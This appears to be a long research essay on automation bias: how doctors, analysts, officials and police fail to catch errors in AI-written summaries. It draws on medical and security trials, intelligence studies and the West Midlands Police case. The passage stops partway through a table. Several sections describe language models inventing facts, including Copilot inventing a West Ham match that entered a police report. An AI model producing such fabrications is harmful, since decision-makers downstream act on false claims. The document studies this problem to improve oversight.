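A study at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, comes closer to a decision chain because one doctor edited a text and another judged the result. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 hospital stays, each with one summary by a doctor and one by a language model. Ten junior doctors reviewed the patients' records for ten minutes and then had three minutes to edit, without knowing whether a doctor or the model had written each summary. They changed 31.5 percent of the machine's text and 44.8 percent of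 the doctors' text. Senior doctors then rated the edited machine summaries three points higher for completeness on a ten-point scale than the edited doctors' summaries, but found more fabrications in them, a difference of about one point.

The editors did not know which summaries came from a machine, so trust in machines is unlikely to be the main reason. The machine drafts may have started with more fabrications, or their polished style may have made fabrications harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. None of the experiments described here varied the document's appearance, so they cannot show whether an official template would make a county executive less likely to question a page.

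People catch far more errors in some other kinds of machine-written text. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. This 88 percent reduction is the highest catch rate in the table for the error-survival model. Misheard words are often absurd, which makes them easier to catch than a plausible fabrication. Omissions may be particularly hard to find, according to the same review. Doctors in one simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, even though the notes were short.

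### Experience, time and effort

Experience protects people to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
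|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups differed by less than three percentage points. A hospital that looked only at ordinary performance would not know how much more vulnerable its newer staff were to wrong suggestions. An operations centre could make the same mistake if it judged its night shift by the many pages that were right.

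*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. It cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made a right decision about ten times as likely (presumably in odds). Wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were when working alone.

These effects may be weaker at work than in experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing work suited to their field. Three other studies with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker bias. But the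 doctors who missed errors in draft replies were also experts on a realistic task, so expertise is not a reliable safeguard when the error is in fluent text.

Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also resisted most bad advice. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they crossed a 25 percent threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, or about 7 percent of all assessments. Such reversals were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. For a county executive, this could mean that haste makes a bad decision worse without making one more likely. The evidence is thin because there were too few usable cases for a formal statistical test.

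Effort also seems to affect whether people correct machine errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. Looking for errors can be exhausting even for people assigned to do it. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of errors in language-model answers, both the evaluators and the analysts reported overwhelming mental load, and the paper acknowledges that this may have affected its results.

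### Citations and trust

A citation should make an answer easier to check, because the reader knows where to look. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use citations this way. Each of 303 people recruited online asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. For one group, the citations were web pages that a search engine had found for the answer. For another, the software picked them at random from pages found for earlier participants' questions.

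People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Relevant citations increased trust more than random ones, but five citations had no more effect than one. Random citations seem to have increased trust only when participants didn't look at them. When they did look, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations.

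Participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8 percent. Moving the mouse over a citation number to see a web address counted as a check, so participants may have read the cited pages much less often. More than half of the people who received citations never checked one. An executive who checked 9.8 percent of claims at random would have about a 73 percent chance of checking none of three decisive claims.

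People who checked gave lower ratings, but this does not prove that checking made them more sceptical. Doubtful people may check more often, as Ding and colleagues' theory predicts. Even the relevant citations were weak evidence, because the chatbot had answered before the search took place and did not draw on the cited pages.

The participants asked everyday search-engine questions and lost nothing by believing a wrong answer. An analyst deciding whether to evacuate a town might check more, though the doctors who sent faulty drafts also had good reason to be careful. After its study of summaries, NYU Langone linked every fact in a machine-written summary to its source, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. These links make checking faster, but Ding and colleagues' results suggest that the hospital should also count how often doctors open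 them, because unopened links may only reassure doctors.

### Warnings, training and a second person

A second experiment in Skitka's NASA report tested several remedies in the flight simulator. The 144 students formed 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. One group was told it could verify the aid's instructions, and another that it had to. A third group learned about errors of commission and omission and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with each instruction.

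Only the lesson about errors reliably reduced how often students followed wrong instructions. Students who had it followed an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 among those ordered to verify. That is about a third fewer than after ordinary training, but still 43 percent of the total. Neither the lesson nor anything else in the experiment reduced errors of omission. Readers who know about automation bias can question a statement in a report, but they still lack any information the report omits.

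The second person made no reliable difference to either kind of error. Participants missed 31 percent of unannounced events on average. Two people who each missed 31 percent independently would together have missed about 10 percent. The co-pilots were also responsible for watching the instruments, but they had multiplication problems to solve at the same time. The result fits the prediction that reviewers with the same screen and the same distractions will miss largely the same things. A second reader who has nothing else to do or who has different sources might still help.

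Longer training may do more, but the evidence is mixed. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, compared with the one hour that some GenAI.mil users signed up for, and planted errors still lowered their scores. The study had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented an even larger loss. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that model support may bring larger benefits when doctors also learn how to use AI.

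Telling people they are responsible does not always make them feel responsible. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly airline-type scenarios in a simulator with modern cockpit automation, and varied how accountable the pilots were held for their performance. Holding pilots more accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern afterwards, so the pilots who felt accountable may also have differed from the others in other ways.

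Some of the pilots also remembered seeing warning signs that had never appeared. This is a serious problem for a decision chain, because if a briefer asks an analyst whether the log confirmed the leak, the analyst might honestly but wrongly say yes, and the briefer would then pass that answer on. A written note of the log entry would be safer than the analyst's memory.

### Explanations, withheld answers and deciding first

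Explaining an output does not reliably help people judge it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether language models over-rely on software tools as people do, and it also summarises the research on human readers. That research shows that explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A quotation from the log beside the claim "Engineer on site" would make checking easy, but three paragraphs on how the model interpreted the log might take longer to read than the log entry.

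Designers can also make a tool withhold its answer when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. On cases where the AI was wrong, they were right 62 percent of the time without it and 50 percent with it. Withholding uncertain answers raised their accuracy to 55 percent, recovering less than half of the loss. False alarms fell from 55 percent with full AI output to 41 percent, close to the 40 percent without AI. However, clinicians missed more cases, possibly because they took a withheld answer as a sign that nothing was wrong. A situation report that leaves out uncertain items could have the same effect, so a tool should at least list what it has left out.

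Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. Several of the experiments above used this order for other reasons, and wrong advice generally did less damage in those experiments.

| Readers | What they saw first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care doctors editing replies | The machine's draft | 65 to 75 percent missed each error |
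| Students in Skitka's first experiment | The aid's instruction alongside the gauges | They followed 65 percent of wrong instructions |
| Young adults identifying aircraft | The picture, and then the advice | They followed about 18 percent of wrong AI advice |
| West Point cadets | The picture, and then the advice | They followed about 8 percent of wrong AI advice |
| Pathologists | The tissue, and then the AI estimate | They abandoned a right answer in 7 percent of all assessments |

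The tasks differ too much for this comparison to prove that the order caused the result. Changing an answer also takes more effort than keeping it, so people who decide first may keep their own mistakes as well as reject the machine's.

Deciding first also takes time. The analyst at the dam would have to read all 300 log entries to form an independent view of the whole situation, which is the work the summary was meant to save. A quicker version would cover only the decisive claims. Before opening the page, the analyst could write down who would need to have seen the leak and what else might explain water on the face of the dam. The second question might lead the analyst to think of an outlet test even though the page leaves it out, something none of the measures in the flight simulator achieved.

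### Rejecting correct advice

Rejecting all machine output can lead to bad decisions, as can relying on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn attribute three deaths in two accidents in 2003 partly to the Patriot missile system's errors in identifying aircraft and partly to crews' habit of defaulting to its automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

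Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. Both rejection rates are probably too high. The paper describes an analysis limited to advice that contradicted a person's first answer. But 702 people had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 45 percent of them, which would make about 1,580 AI trials in total, and the table has 1,592. The table therefore seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the first answer. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would count as rejecting correct advice.

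*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024; results reported in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*) provides stronger evidence, from a trial in medical diagnosis. Fifty doctors had an hour for up to six written cases, with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so most of its potential benefit never reached the doctors' diagnoses. The doctors may have ignored good answers or asked poor questions. Current models are much stronger, which could make the unused benefit larger.

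Combining people and machines can also produce a small gain. Skitka's students had 88.7 correct responses with an aid that was right on 88 events, so they did slightly better than the aid alone and clearly better than students without it. A more useful combination would have kept the near-perfect record that students without the aid had on the events it failed to announce. But the students with the aid would then have had to watch the gauges just as closely, which is the work the aid was meant to spare them.

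*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics in which doctors did not seem to copy a chatbot's conclusions. The trial compared notes by specialists who had help from the chatbot, PreA, with notes by specialists who did not. An automatic classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about whether doctors accept rare errors, because a doctor could accept one false statement in a hundred notes without changing the overall pattern.

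### Why most experiments stop at one reader

Almost all of these experiments test a single reader, or two people at the same screen. Much of the research began in aviation and medicine, where the person who reads the output often acts on it. Testing individuals also takes fewer participants for the same number of results. The 44 doctors in Pakistan provided 44 separate results, but in chains of four they would have provided only 11. Chains are harder to control too, because once the first person edits the text, the second person in each chain receives a different version.

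No experiment described here used intelligence analysts or emergency managers, though Google has run a trial with security analysts. People in a decision chain could catch a larger or smaller share of errors than people did in the medical experiments. A doctor editing a draft has the patient's message on the screen, while a briefer may have only the analyst's page. The briefer may also not know that a machine wrote part of it, in which case training about AI would not prompt a check. However, a later reader may catch an error by knowing something that the first reader did not.

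NYU's study comes closest to measuring which errors get past a first reader, but its senior doctors were looking for faults, whereas an executive with four minutes is looking for a reason to act. A closer test would plant the false line "Engineer on site" in a machine-written page, give analysts and briefers time to work on it, and let some of them see the log. Researchers could then compare how often executives order an evacuation because of the false line when the log was available and when it wasn't. The results would also be relevant to laws that require human oversight of AI, since the person with the authority to stop a decision may be several handoffs away from the sources.

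## Trials and surveys in working organisations

Security analysts at Google investigate alarms, such as a stolen password or an infected laptop, and log what they find as they go. They then write a short summary for managers, auditors and lawyers. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could write the summary instead. Eighteen analysts took part in the second half of 2024, and twelve of them had more than ten years' experience.

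### Google's incident summaries

The researchers picked 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten from each of five common types. They gave each log to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model since replaced by newer ones, and asked for a summary of two or three sentences. Fifteen analysts then read the logs and chose between the machine's summary and the one a colleague had written at the time, labelled only A and B.

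In 211 comparisons, the analysts preferred the human summary 128 times (61 percent). They pointed out a factual fault in the machine's summary 89 times (42 percent) and a missing detail 73 times (35 percent). They criticised the facts in the human summaries only 9 times (4 percent). Each machine summary appeared in about four comparisons, so the share of machine summaries with a false statement could be higher or lower than 42 percent. The analysts typically spent less than three and a half minutes on each incident and named faults only to explain their choice, so they probably left some faults out.

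The faults included most of the kinds that can occur at the dam. One summary implied that security software had stopped some malware before it ran, although its first stage had run. Another referred to a nonexistent project owner who was "working to improve security measures". A third attributed an analyst's advice to a support engineer. One left out that there was no sign that anyone had used an exposed key, which a manager would want to know first. In a later part of the study, an analyst corrected a draft that said a case had been closed because no action was needed. The investigators had closed it for lack of data, so a reader of the draft would have wrongly believed that they had ruled out a problem.

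Some omissions probably came from the instructions. The prompt included instructions to avoid technical words and code, and analysts then marked the summaries down for missing technical details. It also included instructions to stick to facts and make no assumptions, but the summaries still contained invented information. Analysts also credited the machine's summaries 87 times with useful details, which the colleague's version often lacked.

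Next, 15 analysts wrote 142 summaries, 75 by editing a machine draft and 67 from scratch. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures include the time to read an unfamiliar log, which may have hidden a larger saving. The analysts found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48 percent of the drafts and harder for 17 percent. They corrected a factual error, minor or worse, in 59 percent of the drafts.

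Finally, two analysts new to the study compared the 75 edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77 percent), preferred the original in 17, and rated the two equal in 17. This is the study's most encouraging result, but the comparison was unfair. Analysts had written the originals during their normal work, perhaps in a hurry, while the edited drafts came from a second person who read the finished log for a paid study. The improvement may therefore be due as much to the second person as to the model. The 67 summaries written from a blank page under the same conditions would have made a better comparison, but the raters did not judge those.

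### Preference as evidence of truth

The results for each kind of incident show how loosely preference follows accuracy.

| Kind of incident | Preferred the human summary | Found a factual fault in the machine's | Found a detail missing from the machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 79% | 40% | 62% |
| Cloud intrusion | 67% | 51% | 23% |
| Exposed passwords or keys | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| Secret cryptocurrency mining | 49% | 42% | 26% |
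| Phishing | 49% | 34% | 24% |

Analysts found factual faults about equally often in the machine's summaries of malware and of cryptocurrency mining. Yet they strongly preferred the human version for malware and were evenly split on mining. The main difference was in missing details. Analysts complained about the machine's facts in 42 percent of the mining comparisons, so the even split alone does not show that people and the model were equally reliable on those incidents.

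When readers choose which text they prefer, they judge several qualities at once. They can see from the text whether it is clear and detailed, but they have to check the log to know whether it is true. An invented detail can even lead readers to prefer a text, because it makes the text look more complete. At NYU Langone, too, the edited machine summaries seemed more complete but contained more fabrications.

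The analysts who edited the drafts were less impressed with the results than the raters were. Of 13 analysts surveyed afterwards, five thought that editing a machine draft gave a better summary, five thought it gave a worse one and three saw no difference. Kramer and colleagues suggest that the editors may have worried about errors that are rarer or milder in practice than they feared. The editors may also have judged more accurately, since they had just corrected false statements that the raters never saw. A count of the errors left in the 75 edited drafts would help to settle this, but the study reports only which text the raters preferred.

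Several analysts said that checking the machine's facts was tiring, and one said it could take longer than writing the summary. Writing a summary made another analyst step back and confirm that the investigation had answered its original questions and followed up every lead, and this analyst feared losing that check. A tool that takes over the writing removes it. An analyst writing the page about the dam by hand might have stopped at "engineer on site" to ask when the engineer had arrived.

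### What emergency managers asked for

Research with emergency managers has so far dealt more with their needs than with the accuracy of any tool. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025) reports on work by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the US Department of Homeland Security. In three exercises in 2025, emergency and public-safety staff proposed technology for future operations centres and considered its likely impact and feasibility. A central problem was that organisations responding to a disaster lack a shared, timely picture of it because their separate systems leave gaps. Emergency managers wanted live data, maps and AI combined in one view that every state and local government could use.

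The laboratory then reviewed technologies that might provide this, including ways to record provenance, cope with missing or poor data, and investigate incidents involving AI. It divided an AI system into eight layers and excluded two, reasoning and applications, which are roughly where a model would interpret the night's reports and present a page to the duty officer. It also did not have a tool summarise an emergency and then score the summary. The work is therefore good evidence of what managers want, but it does not measure how often such tools make errors.

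A shared picture also has a risk, because once every organisation reads the same page, nobody has a conflicting account that might prompt a phone call about the engineer.

### Government trials in Australia and New Zealand

An early public trial took place at the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services. In January and February 2024, Amazon Web Services used Meta's Llama2-70B to summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. The model summarised only five submissions, according to a Crikey report quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. It had to pick out mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation.

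Five ASIC employees scored these summaries and human ones without knowing that a machine had written some of them. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that the human summaries got 61 of 75 points (81 percent) and the machine's 35 (47 percent). The scores measure quality, not the proportion of statements that were true. The assessors complained of incorrect information, missed points and odd emphasis, and generally agreed that checking the output could create more work. The testers had spent only a week adjusting the model and its prompts. The model is now far out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

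In May 2024, ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee that the machine's summary "wasn't misleading, but it was bland". Amazon's draft report, published later, stated that some of the summaries did contain misleading information. Longo may have had one particular summary in mind. But even though no machine was involved in this handoff, a senator who relied on his answer would not have heard about the errors.

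Later trials have been larger. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covers 218 staff who used Microsoft's office assistant for 14 weeks in 2024. Such a trial is closer to ordinary work, but staff use such an assistant for many tasks, so their overall opinion of it is a poor guide to how often its summaries are wrong. Three New Zealand ministries tried three language models on responses to public consultations, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence*. Consultations are a hard test for a summariser because a minister may need to read the one submission that disagrees with the rest.

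### Banks and financial crime

Banks use machine-written text in live investigations. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. A classifier gives each account a probability of belonging to a mule. Early versions showed analysts a chart of ten numbers, each showing how much one factor contributed to the score. Analysts found the chart slow to read, so the developers had a language model turn the numbers into a few sentences about, for example, a sudden rise in incoming payments. The developers say analysts reported that the sentences helped them decide sooner whether an alert needed a closer look.

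The developers' report is about speed, and a quick first view can still be wrong. They also cite research in which more than 90 percent of non-experts found narratives of this kind convincing, which is as much a reason for care as for confidence. The narrative explains why the classifier flagged the account, which may have little to do with why the money moved. For example, a customer who has just sold a house also has a sudden rise in incoming payments. Putting numbers into words also obscures their size, so a minor factor can seem as important as a decisive one.

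A bank that suspects money laundering must send the authorities a suspicious activity report. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that drafts these reports for human investigators to review and refine. The system's developers say it is faster and more accurate than traditional methods, but they also call invented facts an unacceptable risk in this work. An official who receives such a report sees the bank's narrative without most of the records behind it, and so depends heavily on the investigator's review.

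Tests of LLM tools for fraud detection and trust-and-safety work often leave out human review. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) argues that an evaluation should cover completeness, fidelity to the evidence, usefulness to analysts and the risk of automation bias, as well as accuracy. One system for investigating credit-card fraud was tested on 500 investigations. The evaluation focused on how much evidence the system recovered, whether its reasoning was consistent and how much text it processed, rather than on whether its confidence matched its results or whether a fraudster could deceive it. Another study had a model write justifications in the style of an analyst but reported no comparison with real analysts.

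### How British officials want uncertainty passed on

The last handoff in an intelligence chain goes to someone who has to act on the assessment. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is a study of this step from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Two bodies from earlier in the chain commissioned it: GCHQ, which collects signals intelligence, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which helps turn intelligence into assessments for decision-makers. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mainly analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials had to respond to a threat to an election, using invented results from an imaginary AI classifier.

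The officials questioned the AI results much more closely than they usually question other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and they wanted confirmation from sources a person could interpret. They were willing to start an investigation because of the AI results, but not to take a high-stakes decision on those results alone. Technical knowledge varied widely, and the officials who had it led the conversation. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel confident about deciding.

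Hughes and colleagues recommend that the main text of a written assessment should make sense to a reader with no technical knowledge, and that details of the system's performance should be available on request. They also recommend that experts offer a short briefing on the system's limits before a high-stakes meeting. Participants generally agreed that the finished product would seldom need more than a statement that AI had been used. Even that might be unnecessary in some cases, such as when AI was used to check one source against another. One interviewee worried that describing a tool in detail could lead decision-makers to give it too much weight.

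The study also proposes simplifying the measures of uncertainty at each handoff. Analysts would start with several technical measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data. They would reduce these to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence. This rating would help them choose terms from the standard British vocabulary for probability and confidence.

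The scheme is attractive because a minister can take in one rating in four minutes. But a good model with a doubtful source can get the same rating as a doubtful model with a good source. Someone should phone the caller at the dam in the first case and reread the log in the second. A rating for the whole system is also of little use for a page with dozens of statements, because the reader cannot tell from it which one is wrong. The exercise could not reveal this problem because its imaginary system classified items and did not write prose. The county executive would learn more from a short note beside each decisive claim, such as "one caller, nobody has checked".

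The officials may also be less cautious in practice. They knew that the intelligence came from AI and that researchers were watching, which the study acknowledges may have changed their behaviour. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who were not being watched checked the citations in fewer than one in ten answers.

### The dispute over caution

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US group that works on technology and national security, thinks intelligence agencies are too cautious about AI. Its report with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), accepts that the agencies had good reason to doubt the models of 2024. But it argues that they should prepare for the models of three to five years later, because rivals will use them and analysts without them will miss things. In the report's view, an agency that uses AI risks bad decisions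 based on patterns that no person can verify, but one that does not use it risks an intelligence failure because nobody saw the pattern.

SCSP was right that models would soon be far more capable, but that does not establish that waiting does more harm than adopting early. Comparing the two would require an estimate of the harm from each, and the project measured neither. It drew on two workshops, a literature review and conversations with experts.

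Workshop participants from companies expected that AI would let authors check their own work, so that agencies could remove layers of review. Removing a reviewer who only rereads the page may do little harm, but a model that checks its own draft may repeat the draft's mistakes. Practitioners at the workshops objected that analysts become experts partly by sorting through reports that turn out not to matter, and would lose this experience if a tool filtered those reports out.

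Two essays in the CIA's journal for intelligence professionals stress the opposite risk, though neither is an official agency position. The first, from March 2024, grants that models can save time on routine work but calls the rush to put them into the most sensitive systems irresponsible. Its author argues that intelligence work depends on incomplete evidence about people who are trying to deceive, and that models are poorly suited to working with such evidence.

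The second essay, from June 2026, argues that a model influences an analyst well before the conclusion, by framing the problem and suggesting which explanations to consider. For example, an analyst who begins with a page that reads "Dam leaking" is likely to ask how bad the leak is, while one who begins with the log may ask whether there is a leak. The essay recommends marking which parts a machine contributed, recording the prompts, and using several models so that analysts do not all reach the same answer. The last measure may help less than the author hopes, because models from different companies share many of their mistakes.

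These claims have very different support:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| People prefer a machine draft that an analyst has edited to the original human summary | Data: 150 comparisons by two analysts at Google |
| AI could save an intelligence analyst more than 45 days a year | A 2019 estimate, cited by Hughes and colleagues, from before ChatGPT existed |
| Agencies that do not adopt AI risk missing important patterns | Judgement of workshop participants and interviewees |
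| Senior officials want more assurance about AI than about other sources | Observation of 16 people in one exercise |
| A good tool makes its users careless | Data from recruiters, in an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua that the 2024 essay cites |
| Fluent drafts shape which explanations an analyst considers | Professional judgement and theories of cognition |

Practitioners' judgement deserves some weight because they know where their own work goes wrong. But both camps are experienced and they disagree, so experience alone cannot settle which risk is larger.

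### What the field evidence lacks

Most of these trials have no known truth to score against. Google's analysts compared each summary with the log, but people write such logs during an investigation, and early guesses can remain in them after the facts have changed, so a summary that repeats a wrong guess would pass. In intelligence work, the truth may come out years later or never. This weakens SCSP's suggestion that agencies could judge AI by its record, as they do a human source, because a record is useful only if someone finds out which reports were right.

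Undetected errors do not appear in an organisation's own figures. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors a month and staff correct 30 of them. If corrections fall to 15, the tool may have improved to 50 errors while staff catch the same share as before, or it may still make 100 while staff catch half as many. A manager who sees only the number of corrections cannot tell which has happened, and would probably report either as progress. Kramer and colleagues suggest that analysts regularly review a sample of finished summaries, including some written without AI, which would at least expose some of the errors the first check missed.

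Reports of failed deployments are even scarcer. ASIC's poor result became public because a senator asked for the report. A bank that drops a tool has no similar reason to publish, and an intelligence agency may not be allowed to. The developers of the two banking systems wrote the papers about them, and people seldom write papers about tools that their colleagues stopped using. The published trials therefore probably make the tools look better than they are, and nobody can estimate from the trials by how much. When an assessment fails badly enough, an official inquiry may examine the whole decision chain, using powers that no researcher has.

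## Official inquiries: Iraq's weapons and the West Midlands Police report

Official inquiries traced false claims through decision chains long before language models existed. The US president appointed the Robb-Silberman Commission to find out why the intelligence agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. The commission reported in March 2005 that almost everything the agencies believed about Iraqi mobile laboratories for biological weapons came from one Iraqi engineer, code-named "Curveball", who had made it up.

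### Claims that travelled without their doubts

Curveball had left Iraq for Germany. German intelligence questioned him, refused the Americans direct access to him, and passed its accounts of what he said to the Defense HUMINT Service, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) arm for human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, that service sent out almost 100 reports based on his claims. It saw its job as passing on information and did not try to establish whether he was telling the truth.

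The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' joint assessment for the president and Congress, stated as fact that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological agents. Secretary of State Colin Powell described them to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

Doubts about Curveball went through other channels, and most were not passed on very far. An American doctor who met him in May 2000 thought he had a hangover and worried about his reliability. In autumn 2002 a German official told a senior CIA officer over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. CIA officers argued about the warnings that winter, but neither the estimate nor Powell's speech mentioned them. The CIA's director and his deputy later told the commission that they did not remember hearing any such warning.

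Other sources seemed to confirm the story. One was a defector whom the DIA had labelled a fabricator in a May 2002 notice. But the agency had not withdrawn his reporting, and both the estimate and the speech relied on it.

Shortly before the speech, the doctor objected to using Curveball as a source. A CIA official replied by email that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. A Senate committee published the email in 2004. If the official was right, the claim passed through the whole chain and into the public case for war without changing the decision to go to war.

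### From a Copilot search to a ban on supporters

The MP Paul Kohler brought up the Iraq war intelligence in December 2025, when the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee began to question witnesses about a football match in Birmingham. Aston Villa had played Maccabi Tel Aviv there on 6 November without away supporters, on the advice of West Midlands Police. Much of that advice concerned events a year earlier, when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam. According to the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security's *Disturbances in Amsterdam on 7 and 8 November 2024* (2025), various groups sought each other out in several parts of the city. The violence was worst on the night of 7 to 8 November, when attackers threatened and beat people they took to be Jewish.

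For a large event, British police appoint a gold commander to set the strategy, a silver commander to turn it into a plan, and bronze commanders to each run part of it. Before a risky match, they also brief a safety advisory group, which the local council convenes to recommend conditions for holding the event.

The chain began on 5 September 2025, when the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web, to find out when Maccabi had last played in Britain. Copilot returned a match against West Ham United, a London club, that never took place. Guildford (2026), a letter to the committee from Craig Guildford, the force's chief constable, describes what happened next. The manager emailed the result to the silver commander the same day. It went into the silver commander's plan, and on 17 September the manager included it in a briefing to the first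 meeting of the operation's commanders. Five weeks later it appeared in the force's written report to the advisory group.

At least two sources could have exposed the error. The national football intelligence system, which officers had searched first, held no record of Maccabi playing in Britain. The Metropolitan Police, who would have policed a match at West Ham, could have said at once that none had taken place. Guildford later told MPs that the force had not asked them because the item was irrelevant.

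On 17 September the force was still planning to admit the away fans. That changed after a video call on 1 October between a West Midlands chief inspector, Mick Wilkinson, and three Dutch commanders who had policed the Amsterdam match. Nobody recorded the call. Wilkinson took notes by hand and briefed the silver commander that day and the gold commander the next morning. He typed the notes into an email on 9 October and did not keep the originals. He told MPs that he had wanted fellow professionals to speak candidly.

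Sir Andy Cooke, then head of the inspectorate that examines police forces in England and Wales, had to rely on people's accounts of the call. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a preliminary letter to the Home Secretary, Cooke (2026) concluded that inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said or how Wilkinson had understood it. The email cannot settle either question, because Wilkinson wrote it eight days after the call and after two rounds of oral briefing.

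The silver commander briefed the advisory group on 7 October. Cooke listened to the recording and found nothing materially wrong with the briefing, although a colleague misstated the number of Palestinian flags burned. On 9 October the group's chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for excluding away fans, because the proposal had been challenged.

The gold commander replied on 10 October in a letter that was less accurate than the briefing. It described Maccabi fans setting fire to Palestinian flags, but inspectors found a single report of one person trying to burn a flag. According to the Home Affairs Committee's inquiry report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the letter also described people being thrown into the river and well-organised disorder aimed at Muslim communities.

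At its next meeting, on 16 October, the advisory group decided that Maccabi should get no tickets. Other officers briefed the group that day, and Cooke found that they did not repeat the letter's errors. The decision drew heavy public criticism, including from the Prime Minister. The chair then asked for a written account of the intelligence, which the group would rely on for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The silver commander produced it for a meeting on 24 October.

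The police therefore became less accurate as the group asked them for more support. A request for a clearer rationale produces reasons in favour of a conclusion without testing them, even though it can look like a check. The Home Affairs Committee similarly criticised the group for giving the force an opportunity to "further harden their evidence".

### Eight statements about Maccabi's supporters

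Inspectors compared the report of 24 October with official Dutch documents and with what the Dutch commanders told them. They listed eight errors.

| What the police wrote | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last match in Britain was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers over a number of days | Police records of the Dutch briefing had about 2,000; the Dutch said 1,200 |
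| More than 200 of the travelling fans had links to the Israeli armed forces | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| About 500 to 600 fans "apparently intentionally" targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | The Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down; official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
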